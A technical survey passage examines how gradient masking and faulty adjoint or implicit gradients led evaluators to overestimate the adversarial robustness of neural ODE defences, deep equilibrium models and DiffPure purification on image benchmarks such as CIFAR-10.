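For their main comparison, Kang and colleagues took a large residual network trained with TRADES, the form of adversarial training that Huang and colleagues also used as a baseline. They froze all but the final layer, trained a SODEF with T = 5 on the network's 640 features, and ran AutoAttack on both networks. APGD is AutoAttack's variant of PGD, and DLR is its rescaling-invariant loss. "Targeted" attacks push inputs toward particular wrong classes.

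| Attack | TRADES, 8/255 | With SODEF, 8/255 | TRADES, Euclidean 0.5 | With SODEF, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% | 61.74% | 74.35% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% | 59.22% | 68.55% |
| Square | 59.12% | 62.21% | 72.65% | 76.02% |
| FAB, targeted | 54.18% | 82.92% | 60.31% | 83.15% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69% | 57.76% | 59.42% | 67.75% |

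The claim rests on the last row, where robust accuracy rises from 53.69% to 57.76% at 8/255. The gain is twice as large when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change to the input.

The other rows at 8/255 already show signs of gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the least effective of the four attacks without SODEF, as expected, but the most effective with it. SODEF raised accuracy by 3 points under Square, but by 10 to 29 points under the three attacks that use gradients. FAB changed the decision on only about 2% of the images. It uses the gradient to estimate where the class boundary lies, so errors in the gradient's size, as well as its direction, probably make it less effective.

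The attacks also overlapped less with SODEF added. On the TRADES network, targeted APGD came within 0.01 points of the full AutoAttack result, so the other three attacks found almost nothing that it had missed. With SODEF, accuracy under the full AutoAttack was more than four points lower than under any single attack. Each attack missed images that another could break, so there are probably other breakable images that all four missed.

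The Euclidean columns look less suspicious because Square was less effective there than both versions of APGD, with and without SODEF. Yet robustness was overestimated more under the Euclidean limit than under 8/255, so the usual ranking of attacks does not prove that the gradients are sound.

### Attacks transferred from the original classifier

Kang and colleagues ran a transfer attack. In the notes to their published code, they report that SODEF kept 61.94% accuracy on images that AutoAttack had made on the TRADES network. This accuracy was higher than under the direct attack, so the test seemed to show no sign of masking.

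Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, traced this to AutoAttack's default of returning the original image when the network already misclassifies it or when no attack succeeds. The TRADES network misclassified 14.5% of the images from the start, and no attack succeeded on another 53.7%, so about two thirds of the "adversarial" images that Kang and colleagues gave to SODEF were unaltered.

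As a result, SODEF would have scored about 53% on this test even if it had no robustness at all. It is almost as accurate as the TRADES network on clean images, so it presumably classifies nearly all of the 53.7% correctly when they are unaltered.

The altered images were also weak because AutoAttack stops altering an image once the network misclassifies it, which often leaves the image just past the class boundary. SODEF uses the same features, but its boundaries are in slightly different places, which can be enough to restore the correct decision.

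Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on the TRADES network for 100 iterations from every clean image and kept the high-loss image even if the TRADES network still classified it correctly. They did this with cross-entropy, the CW loss and the targeted DLR loss, and counted an attack as successful if any of the resulting images changed SODEF's decision. The table shows their figures for 1,000 test images.

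| Limit | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | SODEF, AutoAttack images | SODEF, APGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Euclidean 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The middle column roughly reproduces Kang and colleagues' transfer result. The gain from SODEF disappears in the last column. The attack never used a gradient from the ODE layer, so a fault in that gradient could not affect it.

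The result is better evidence that SODEF does not help than that it does harm. The difference of 1.7 points corresponds to 17 images out of 1,000, and the difference at the Euclidean limit is 9 images. An attack that ignores the ODE layer is unlikely to find all of SODEF's weaknesses, so SODEF's true robust accuracy is probably lower than 52.2%. Classification with SODEF also took about twice as long. Croce and colleagues tested eight other defences that adapt their computation to each input, and found that all nine papers, including SODEF's, had overestimated robust accuracy.

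#### The larger model

Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network from Rebuffi and colleagues, which had been trained adversarially with extra data and was among the most robust available in 2021. In the code notes, Kang and colleagues report that SODEF raised the network's accuracy from 66.58% to 71.28% under AutoAttack and from 92.23% to 93.73% on clean images. When they again transferred AutoAttack images from the original network, accuracy was 73.38%. By the same reasoning as before, this test had a floor of about 66%.

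RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists this model's 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack alongside a best known robust accuracy of 64.20%. The lower figure comes from combining AutoAttack with APGD images transferred from Rebuffi and colleagues' network. That network's own best known robust accuracy is 66.56%, so SODEF ranks five places below the network it builds on.

The higher accuracy on clean images is real, since measuring it requires no attack. With the larger network, SODEF seems to have traded robustness for clean accuracy. The loss of 2.4 points is more convincing than the 1.7 points on the TRADES network, because it is larger and RobustBench normally evaluates CIFAR-10 models on the full test set of 10,000 images.

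### Attacks with the solver's own gradient

A transfer attack can show that a direct attack failed, but not what was wrong with its gradient. Lee and Kim (2023) offer an explanation for SODEF in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They note that the original evaluation computed the ODE layer's gradient with the adjoint method. They replaced this with direct back-propagation through the solver's steps and ran the standard version of AutoAttack at 8/255.

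| Network and gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRADES without SODEF | 53.69% |
| SODEF, adjoint method | 57.76% |
| SODEF, direct back-propagation | 49.28% |

This is close to the controlled comparison that SOBlock lacks. Changing only the gradient lowered measured robust accuracy by 8.5 points. Square Attack does not use gradients, so the drop must come from the other attacks in the set.

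The first two figures match those of Kang and colleagues to two decimal places, so Lee and Kim probably took them from the original paper instead of measuring them again. If so, the control is imperfect, because a difference in software or solver settings could explain part of the drop. Lee and Kim also don't report results for each attack separately, which would have shown whether Square was again the least effective.

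Still, the result narrows down the cause of the masking. If the true gradient had shrunk to zero at T = 5, or if jumps in the output had made it useless, direct back-propagation should have failed too. Instead, it worked better than the adjoint method, which suggests that the deployed function had usable gradients but the adjoint method did not compute them accurately. The adjoint method is poorly suited to SODEF because contracting dynamics magnify the errors of the backward solve.

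By Lee and Kim's figure of 49.28%, SODEF was 4.4 points less robust than the TRADES network alone. The ODE layer had therefore reduced robustness, and the adjoint method had made this loss look like a gain of about the same size.

### Kang and colleagues' own tests for masking

Kang and colleagues discuss masking twice and reach different conclusions. In the main text, they attacked a SODEF whose feature extractor had no adversarial training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.59% under direct PGD, but 34% on PGD images transferred from a ResNet18 without an ODE layer. They suggest that ODEs may have an "obfuscated gradient masking effect", citing Huang and colleagues. But they add that SODEF still did better under the transfer attack than other neural ODEs did under direct attack, where those models scored below 4%.

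That comparison does not support the claim, because the 34% from the transfer attack is only an upper estimate and the direct attack was crude. The direct attack's step size of 0.1 was as large as the perturbation limit, so each pixel could only keep its original value or move to either end of the allowed range.

In the appendix, they tested for masking with a simplified SODEF and concluded that the ODE layer does not mask the gradient. This time the direct attack was stronger. It left 29.2%, while images from two networks without an ODE layer left 43.9% and 51.3%. But the simplified layer follows

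dz/dt = −CCᵀz

where C is a learned matrix. The exact solution of this equation is a fixed matrix multiplied by z(0), so the ODE layer and the final layer together amount to a single linear layer. Because f is linear, the adjoint method also cannot go wrong by recovering the wrong states. If all eigenvalues are negative, as intended, there is only one equilibrium, at zero, and all classes share it. The test is probably right about this network, but it leaves out what makes the full SODEF hard to attack.

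A third experiment compared solvers under FGSM. SODEF kept 68.05% accuracy with an adaptive fifth-order solver and between 69.50% and 70.86% with fixed steps of 0.05. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found high scores only with adaptive solvers. The SODEF results suggest that its robustness to FGSM didn't come from adaptive steps, but they don't rule out kinds of masking that can also occur with fixed steps.

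Results for plain neural ODEs support the same interpretation. Kang and colleagues' versions used the same adaptive fifth-order solver as SODEF but not the stability penalties, and PGD reduced their accuracy to 3.21% on CIFAR-10. The solver alone was not enough to withstand PGD here, and SODEF's high score appeared only when training also made the dynamics contract.

### Longer integration

Kang and colleagues' highest scores come from networks that nobody has re-evaluated in either of these ways. They added SODEF to classifiers that had not been adversarially trained, trained the whole network, and varied the integration time T. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5.

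| Attack | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 6 | T = 7 | T = 8 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.10% | 95.05% | 95.00% | 94.92% | 95.10% | 95.02% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 3.52% | 8.59% | 12.59% | 73.05% | 92.41% | 92.67% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 8.20% | 9.49% | 11.58% | 71.06% | 92.19% | 91.80% |
| FAB, targeted | 26.95% | 95.05% | 95.00% | 94.92% | 95.10% | 95.02% |
| Square | 73.95% | 80.30% | 80.62% | 81.30% | 80.86% | 85.55% |
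| AutoAttack | 0.10% | 3.34% | 4.52% | 24.22% | 80.16% | 82.81% |

At T = 10, this would make SODEF about as robust as the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison, which scored 82.32% at the same limit. Kang and colleagues attribute the rise to stability, since longer integration brings the perturbed state closer to the equilibrium.

The results of the separate attacks make this hard to believe. From T = 5 onwards, accuracy under FAB equals accuracy on clean images to two decimal places, so FAB apparently found no adversarial inputs. At T = 5 and T = 6, APGD found them for most test images, so FAB was failing there. At T = 8, both versions of APGD failed almost as badly as FAB, and Square became the most effective attack by more than 11 points.

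The rise is also abrupt. Robust accuracy went from under 5% at T = 6 to 80% at T = 8, although the horizon grew by only a third. Errors in the adjoint method can produce a threshold like this, because they grow exponentially with T. In a layer that contracts at a rate of 2, for example, an error of 10⁻⁷ at the end of the path grows to 0.02 when the method solves back over T = 6, and to 0.9 over T = 8. An error of 0.02 would hardly affect an attack, but one of 0.9 could make the recovered states useless. A real gain in robustness could in principle be abrupt too, since Kang and colleagues seem to have trained a new network for each T.

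SODEF's 86.75% under Square at T = 10 is also no evidence that its 79.10% under AutoAttack is real. In the same experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the network without an ODE layer kept 84.52% under Square but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Square is evidently too weak at this limit to distinguish a robust network from one with no robustness.

Two tests that take little compute would give a clearer answer. Evaluators could run the adversarial images from the T = 6 network on the T = 8 network, and repeat AutoAttack at T = 8 with direct back-propagation. If accuracy fell to a few percent in either test, most of the apparent robustness would be measurement error.

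### ASODE

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System*, Li, Zou and Liu (2022) proposed a successor called ASODE and reported that it beats SODEF. ASODE applies the neural ODE to the image itself, before the classifier, and lets f change slowly with time. The ODE is meant to remove the perturbation by carrying the attacked image back to the clean one. Li and colleagues fairly criticize SODEF for depending too much on its feature extractor, because its ODE layer will settle on the wrong features if the extractor supplies them.

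ASODE aims to make every clean image an equilibrium that attracts the images around it, but it also assumes that each clean image has a small neighbourhood that contains only clean images. These conditions contradict each other, because the neighbouring clean images would also be equilibria and so would never move towards the first one. Kang and colleagues had already proved a version of this for feature vectors, which is why they asked only for a limited number of equilibria. ASODE's training penalties can still have some useful effect, but the stability theorem does not describe the trained network.

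Li and colleagues tested ASODE only with FGSM and PGD. They ran no gradient-free attack, transfer attack or AutoAttack, and they do not discuss gradient masking.

| Data, attack | SODEF | ASODE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 63.36% | 65.13% |
| MNIST, PGD | 45.25% | 46.85% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 68.05% | 69.94% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 55.59% | 57.35% |

The margins are less than two points, and the methods may not have been tested under the same conditions. Li and colleagues state that they re-implemented the earlier methods, but all four SODEF figures are identical to those in Kang and colleagues' paper. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give a perturbation limit of 0.031, while Kang and colleagues used 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, which would be about 0.02 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. ASODE improves on SODEF's PGD score of 55.59%, which Kang and colleagues' transfer attack had already reduced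 to 34%.

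## Deep equilibrium models: gradients from a fixed-point solver

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) replaces a stack of layers with a single layer f and uses a solver to search for a state that f leaves unchanged, whereas a neural ODE's solver follows a path. The usual gradient formula assumes that the DEQ's solver found this state. If the solver stopped too early, an attack that relies on the formula can fail even though the network is easy to fool.

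### How the model computes its output

For an image x, the model searches for a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

and computes the class scores from it. Such a state is called a fixed point. The simplest way to find it is to start from z₀ = 0 and repeat zₙ₊₁ = f(zₙ, x). This amounts to an ordinary network whose layers share the same weights and all receive the image.

Many DEQs use Broyden's method, which usually needs fewer iterations. With g(z) = f(z, x) − z for the remaining error, it updates the state by

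zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − α · Bₙ · g(zₙ)

Here α is a step size, and Bₙ approximates the inverse of the matrix of slopes of g. After each step, the solver updates Bₙ using the changes in z and g, so it never computes that matrix.

The solver stops after a set number of iterations or once the error is within a tolerance. If it stops after N iterations, the deployed function uses z_N instead of the exact fixed point z*. An adaptive ODE solver can mislead an attack through its choice of step lengths. A DEQ solver with a fixed number of iterations doesn't accept or reject steps, so the concern is how close z_N is to z*.

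### The implicit gradient and when it is valid

Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*, x) with respect to x gives

dz*/dx = ∂f/∂z · dz*/dx + ∂f/∂x

and solving for dz*/dx gives the implicit gradient:

dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x

The formula uses the derivatives of f at z* and doesn't need the solver's earlier states, so it saves memory, as the adjoint method does for neural ODEs. Like that method, it gives the gradient of the ideal equation. In practice, software avoids inverting the matrix by solving u = u · ∂f/∂z + ∂L/∂z for the row vector u with a second fixed-point solver. It then multiplies u by ∂f/∂x.

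The derivation requires z* = f(z*, x) to hold at x and all nearby inputs. At a state z_N that is not a fixed point, the formula still returns a gradient, but generally not the gradient of the deployed function.

The matrix I − ∂f/∂z must also be invertible, so ∂f/∂z must not have an eigenvalue of 1. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) describes points where this condition fails because two fixed points merge. A network with several fixed points needs a rule for choosing one of them.

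When a DEQ has more than one stable fixed point, the solver and its starting state determine which one it reaches. For example, z = tanh(2z + x) has stable fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96 when x is close to zero. Plain iteration from z = 0 reaches the upper one if x is slightly positive and the lower one if x is slightly negative. The output therefore jumps by about 1.9 at x = 0, while the implicit gradient on either side is only about 0.1.

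#### An example with the wrong sign

Suppose the state has two coordinates, a and b, the output is their sum, and a single pixel x feeds both:

a ← 0.9a + x and b ← −8x

The second coordinate settles after one step. The first takes much longer, and after n steps from zero it equals 10 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) · x. At the fixed point it is 10x, so the implicit gradient of the output is 10 − 8 = +2.

| Solver steps | Slope of a | Slope of the deployed output |
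|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −7.00 |
| 8 | 5.70 | −2.30 |
| 15 | 7.94 | −0.06 |
| 16 | 8.15 | +0.15 |
| 30 | 9.58 | +1.58 |
| Fixed point | 10.00 | +2.00 |

The implicit gradient has the wrong sign for any model that stops after 15 steps or fewer. For example, the eight-step model outputs −1.15 at x = 0.5. Suppose the class changes when the output falls below −1.2, and the perturbation limit is 0.05. An attack that uses the implicit gradient lowers x to 0.45, which raises the output to −1.04, so the attack fails. Raising x to 0.55 would have given −1.27 and changed the class.

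This can happen even when the solver error is small. After eight steps, applying f once more changes the state by only 4% of its length, although a is still 43% below its final value. Broyden's method would solve this small linear problem in a few steps, but in a large nonlinear network it can also stop before reaching the fixed point.

### Adversarial training without a fixed point

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) found this failure in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their DEQ-Large processes the image at four resolutions and has 10 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-18. It runs Broyden's method for 8 iterations in the forward pass and 7 for the gradient. They trained it adversarially, using ten PGD steps of size 2/255 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

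They used two kinds of gradient, both for training and for attacks. One was the implicit gradient. The other, the unrolled gradient, starts from the solver's last state and runs five more steps of the form

ẑ ← (1 − λ) · ẑ + λ · f(ẑ, x), with λ = 0.5

It then back-propagates through these five steps only. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under attack. PGD used ten steps.

| Training gradient, iterations forward/backward | Clean | PGD, implicit gradient | PGD, unrolled gradient | Square |
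|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, 8/7 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 5.95% |
| Implicit, 18/20 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 47.20% |
| Implicit, 30/30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | not reported |
| Implicit, 50/50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | not reported |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | 78.03% | 48.03% | 42.67% | 45.34% |

In the first row, PGD with the implicit gradient made the network slightly more accurate than on clean images, and accuracy was still 80.10% with 1,000 steps. Square Attack reduced it to 5.95%, so PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 74 percentage points. The solver was far from a fixed point, with a relative error, ‖f(z, x) − z‖ / ‖f(z, x)‖, above 0.75 at every iteration.

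The gain in accuracy suggests that the gradient often pointed the wrong way, as in the two-coordinate example. The network could also have learned to recognise images altered in this way, since it had trained on them. Yang and colleagues made masking more likely by keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD that used the same gradient as training. This selection favours networks on which that gradient fails.

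The first row is a cleaner test than the solver comparison for SONet and SOBlock, because it compares two gradients on the same weights. Changing only the gradient lowered measured accuracy by 43 points. The unrolled gradient still worked poorly for attacks, since Square, which uses no gradient, found far more adversarial inputs.

In the two-coordinate example, the unrolled gradient is about −5.5, which is too large but has the correct sign. Like stopping the solver early, using only five damped steps leaves out most of the slow growth in a. With many more unrolled steps, the gradient would approach +2 and have the wrong sign again.

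Adversarial training relies on strong attacks, but the training attacks also followed the bad gradient, so the network learned almost no robustness. With 18 forward iterations, the relative error became small, the two gradients gave nearly the same accuracy, and PGD was again more effective than Square. Each row is a newly trained network, so the rows differ in weights as well as solver settings. Training with 50 iterations in each direction was about five times slower than with 8 and 7.

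Yang and colleagues also tried to make the solver converge in 8 iterations by penalising large slopes ∂f/∂z. Even with eight times the usual penalty, the relative error stayed above 0.6. In that run, the largest eigenvalue of ∂f/∂z grew far above 1 in magnitude, so plain iteration would move away from a fixed point. Measured accuracy under PGD still exceeded 60%.

Training with the unrolled gradient reduced the relative error to 0.04 in 8 iterations. But the implicit gradient still gave a weaker attack on this network, leaving 48.03% accuracy compared with 42.67%. Running the backward solver for up to 20 iterations lowered accuracy by only about one point, so an unfinished backward solve explains little of the gap.

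### Attacks on intermediate states

A DEQ's states all have the same shape, so the final classifier can take any of them as input. Yang and colleagues found that classifying from states before the last one gave much higher accuracy under PGD, so they tested two defences. One stops the solver early, at the state that gave the highest accuracy under PGD on separate validation images. The other averages all the states.

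They attribute the high accuracy of early states to gradient obfuscation, because the usual attacks take the gradient at the last state without accounting for the path that led to it. It is simpler to describe these attacks as targeting the wrong output. A model that stops early computes a different function from the one attacked, so images made for the last state amount to a transfer attack, as with Carrara and colleagues' mismatched tolerances.

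To attack the earlier states, Yang and colleagues estimated gradients in two ways:

- The simultaneous adjoint updates an estimate of u alongside each forward iteration. It uses the slopes at the current state zₙ and reuses Broyden's matrix Bₙ.
- Unrolled intermediates start from an earlier state zₙ, run a few damped steps from there, and back-propagate through those steps.

An attack can use one of these gradients or average them over several states. The table compares PGD through the last state, using the unrolled gradient, with the most effective PGD attack of any kind.

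| Network | Output used | Clean | PGD through last state | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, 8/7 | Last state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | Early state | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | Average | 79.67% | 49.02% | 47.12% |
| Implicit, 50/50 | Last state | 73.51% | 36.70% | 36.70% |
| Implicit, 50/50 | Early state | 86.98% | 73.93% | 12.44% |
| Implicit, 50/50 | Average | 75.12% | 39.18% | 39.18% |

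Stopping early appeared to double the robust accuracy of the 50-iteration network, but in fact reduced it to at most 12.44%. Averaging performed better under attack, but the attacks may still have missed adversarial inputs, because both gradient estimates only approximate the deployed function's gradient. Back-propagating through all eight Broyden steps, including the updates to Bₙ, would give that gradient up to rounding. Yang and colleagues' comparisons do not include an attack that does this, although eight steps should fit in memory.

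In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) differentiated through the iterations of a related kind of network, which runs until its layers reach a steady state. The image does not affect the output layer in the first three time steps, so an attack has no gradient to follow there. PGD became more effective with more time steps, up to about 70, after which its effectiveness levelled off. An evaluator can use such a plateau to decide how many iterations an attack needs, although a vanished gradient can also cause a plateau.

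### Robustness after the repaired attacks

Yang and colleagues compared the averaging defence with ordinary adversarially trained networks of similar size. DEQ-XL has 48 million parameters, as does WRN-34-10.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large, averaged | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
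| DEQ-XL, averaged | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Judged by the lower of the two attack scores, each DEQ is within 1.5 points of the ordinary network, so their robustness is comparable. This result depends on the averaging. With the last state as the output, as in a standard DEQ, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.27% for DEQ-Large and 43.97% for DEQ-XL, 11 and 8 points below the ordinary networks.

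AutoAttack was also weaker than ten-step PGD on both averaged DEQs, which is unusual. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to the approximate gradients. So the robustness figures for the DEQs are more likely to be too high than those for the ordinary networks.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues searched more thoroughly for the best gradient. They tried 144 attacks, combining each of the eight starting states with one to nine unrolled steps and two values of λ. The strongest attacks started from the middle states, z₃ to z₅, and the strongest of these unrolled five steps from z₃ with λ = 0.5.

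The starting state mattered little on their most robust network. With the best number of steps for each, accuracy under PGD was 55.18% from z₃ and 55.68% from the last state, z₈. Across eight networks, the best intermediate attack left accuracy 0.9 to 5.7 points lower than ordinary PGD did. Masking was therefore still measurable, but much smaller than in the network that had failed to reach its fixed point.

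In the follow-up, the DEQ's robust accuracy with standard adversarial training was 47.58%, compared with 48.51% for ResNet-18. With TRADES, the DEQ reached 50.33% and ResNet-18 reached 49.14%. Two additions raised the DEQ's TRADES figure to 51.50%. One computes the training loss at randomly chosen intermediate states. The other adjusts the image while the solver runs, so that the network becomes more certain of its prediction.

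The second addition deserves some suspicion, because the attack's gradient leaves out the adjustments to the image. Croce and colleagues had found that evaluations often overestimate the robustness of such defences. The DEQ that used only the first addition scored 49.64%, about the same as ResNet-18.

Other tests of the combined defence were more reassuring because, as expected, a gradient-based attack lowered accuracy more than a gradient-free one. Accuracy was 53.29% under AutoAttack's PGD variant on the full test set and 67.00% under Square on 1,000 images. But when the PGD variant unrolled four or six steps instead of five, accuracy was about 57%. The result still depends on how the attack approximates the gradient, so 51.50% may not be close to the true value.

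Later designs try to remove the approximation or guarantee convergence. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) propose a model that allows exact gradients. They wanted to make training more stable, but an attack could use the same gradients. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) restricts the layers so that the forward and backward solvers both converge, but still refers to Yang, Pang and Liu for correct attack methods.

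### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given limit changes the decision, so it doesn't depend on an attack finding the right gradient. Monotone DEQs are well suited to certification because constraints on their weights guarantee a single fixed point and a solver that converges to it.

One type of certificate limits how quickly the class scores can change. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) describes the use of such Lipschitz bounds for monotone DEQs. Suppose a perturbation of Euclidean length d can change the vector of class scores by at most K · d. If the correct class leads every other by at least m, the decision cannot change while

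d < m / (√2 · K)

In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, Wei and Kolter (2022) instead start from the range of values each pixel can take. They compute lower and upper bounds on the output by solving a second fixed-point equation, and prove that its solution exists and is unique for their type of layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

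These certificates apply to the exact fixed point, but the deployed function stops at z_N, so they don't strictly cover it unless the solver's remaining error is too small to affect the decision. For a monotone model, the evaluator can run the solver until the error is that small.

Certified accuracy is usually lower than accuracy measured under attack. In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) certified 35.28% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but only 5.55% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes. The CIFAR-10 figure is a lower bound for their own network, so it cannot be combined with the attack results for DEQ-Large to bound either network's robust accuracy from both sides.

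Randomised smoothing also works for DEQs that aren't guaranteed to converge. It classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and chooses the most common prediction. The robustness certificate applies to this majority vote and needs only the network's outputs, so it accounts for any solver error. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 noisy copies per image for a certificate with 99.9% confidence.

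| CIFAR-10 network | No perturbation | Certified, Euclidean 0.25 | Certified, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ, 1 solver step | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| DEQ, 5 solver steps | 50% | 41% | 32% |
| DEQ, 30 solver steps | 67% | 55% | 45% |
| ResNet-110 | 65% | 54% | 41% |

Stopping the solver early lowered certified accuracy at both limits, largely because the network made more mistakes even without a perturbation. With 30 steps, the DEQ was about as robust by this measure as an ordinary residual network, but certifying one image took almost 13 seconds. Gao and colleagues reduced this to about 2.6 seconds by starting the solver for each noisy copy of the image from the previous copy's solution, and certified accuracy at the 0.5 limit remained 45%.

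## Diffusion purification: gradients from the adjoint method

A purifier tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Purifiers based on diffusion models do this with a numerical solver, often in 100 steps or more, and the gradient of the whole system has to pass back through every step. The best-known of these purifiers, DiffPure, kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its designers attacked it with adjoint gradients. Later attacks reduced this to about 46%. Errors in the adjoint method explain much of the difference, but evaluators have also overestimated purifiers' robustness because purifiers are random and slow.

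### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images, usually in order to generate new ones. DiffPure comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). It first mixes the attacked image xₐ with random noise ξ:

x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ξ

The time t* sets the amount of noise, and t = 1 gives almost pure noise. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at that time, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 for pixel values between −1 and 1.

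The solver then works back from t* to 0. A step of length h computes

x(t − h) = x(t) + h · β(t) · [½ · x(t) + s(x(t), t)] + √(h · β(t)) · ξₜ

Here β(t) is the rate at which the first stage adds noise at time t, and ξₜ is fresh random noise. The trained network s estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The formula is Euler's method with noise added at each step, and it approximates a stochastic differential equation (SDE). With h = 0.001, the solver takes 100 steps before the classifier receives the image.

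The noise alone is too small to drown out a full-size perturbation. A limit of 8/255 lets an attack change each pixel value by only 0.063 on this scale, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, but the changes add up over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear units. Along its own direction, the perturbation is about ten times as large as the typical noise, so the denoising network has to remove most of the perturbation.

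Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, and they bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original. Neither result guarantees robustness, because the distributions can move closer while many attacked images stay harmful, and the bound is never smaller than the perturbation.

### The adjoint method in DiffPure

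As with neural ODEs, back-propagation through the solver needs more memory with every step. Evaluators of earlier purifiers had avoided this problem by using gradient-free attacks or BPDA. Nie and colleagues instead saved memory with a version of the adjoint method for SDEs, which starts from the purified image and solves backwards with the same random noise. They note that the result is close to the true gradient if the solver's numerical error is small.

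DiffPure was tested with AutoAttack at 8/255 on 512 test images, using adjoint gradients averaged over 20 random runs. It kept 70.64% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. A BPDA attack with averaging, the usual test for purifiers, left 81.40% robust accuracy, so the adjoint attack was stricter.

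A simplified case shows how the adjoint gradient can go wrong here. Suppose clean images vary very little in one direction, with a standard deviation of one brightness level (0.0078 on the scale from −1 to 1), and follow a normal distribution. Let v(t) be the variance in this direction once noise is present. The exact score is then −x/v(t), and one solver step multiplies a small difference between two states by

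1 + ½ · hβ − hβ/v

The solver's last step starts at t = 0.001, where hβ is 0.000120 and v is 0.000171, so the factor is about +0.30. An adjoint solver with Euler steps of the same length starts at t = 0, where hβ is 0.000100 and v is 0.0000615, so the factor is −0.63. The remaining factors are all positive, so the adjoint gradient in this direction has the wrong sign.

Gholami and colleagues described this mismatch, in which the adjoint calculation uses the slope at the wrong end of each step. In the simplified case, it reverses the gradient's sign in every direction in which clean images vary by less than about 1.3 brightness levels. A real denoising network may be less steep near t = 0, so the example shows only a possible cause, and someone would still have to measure it in DiffPure.

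### A surrogate process with fewer steps

Lee and Kim, who also replaced adjoint gradients in their test of SODEF, compared two ways of computing gradients to attack DiffPure. They ran PGD for 200 iterations on a fixed set of 512 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and each gradient averaged over 20 random runs. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from what they call a surrogate process.

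The surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. For example, an attacker can replace 100 steps of 0.001 with 10 steps of 0.01. Ten steps fit in memory, so ordinary back-propagation gives the surrogate's exact gradient. The attacker uses the surrogate only to create the adversarial image, then tests that image on the full purifier.

This makes the surrogate attack a transfer attack between two solvers that share a denoising network and a classifier. It can fail if the solvers respond differently to the perturbation, but its successes are valid because success is measured on the deployed purifier. The drop of 27.5 percentage points therefore shows that the attack with adjoint gradients had missed many adversarial images.

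Lee and Kim also ran AutoAttack with surrogate gradients. It left 63.60%, so it was much weaker than PGD. Combining their results with the original one gives the following picture:

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Replacing the adjoint gradient lowered robust accuracy by 7 points under AutoAttack and by 27.5 points under PGD. With the adjoint gradient, switching from AutoAttack to PGD did not lower robust accuracy. Because the gradient's effect depends on the attack, no fixed share of the original overestimate can be assigned to the adjoint method. The first figure also comes from a separate evaluation, so small differences between the cells may be due to the set-up.

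### Other reasons for a high score

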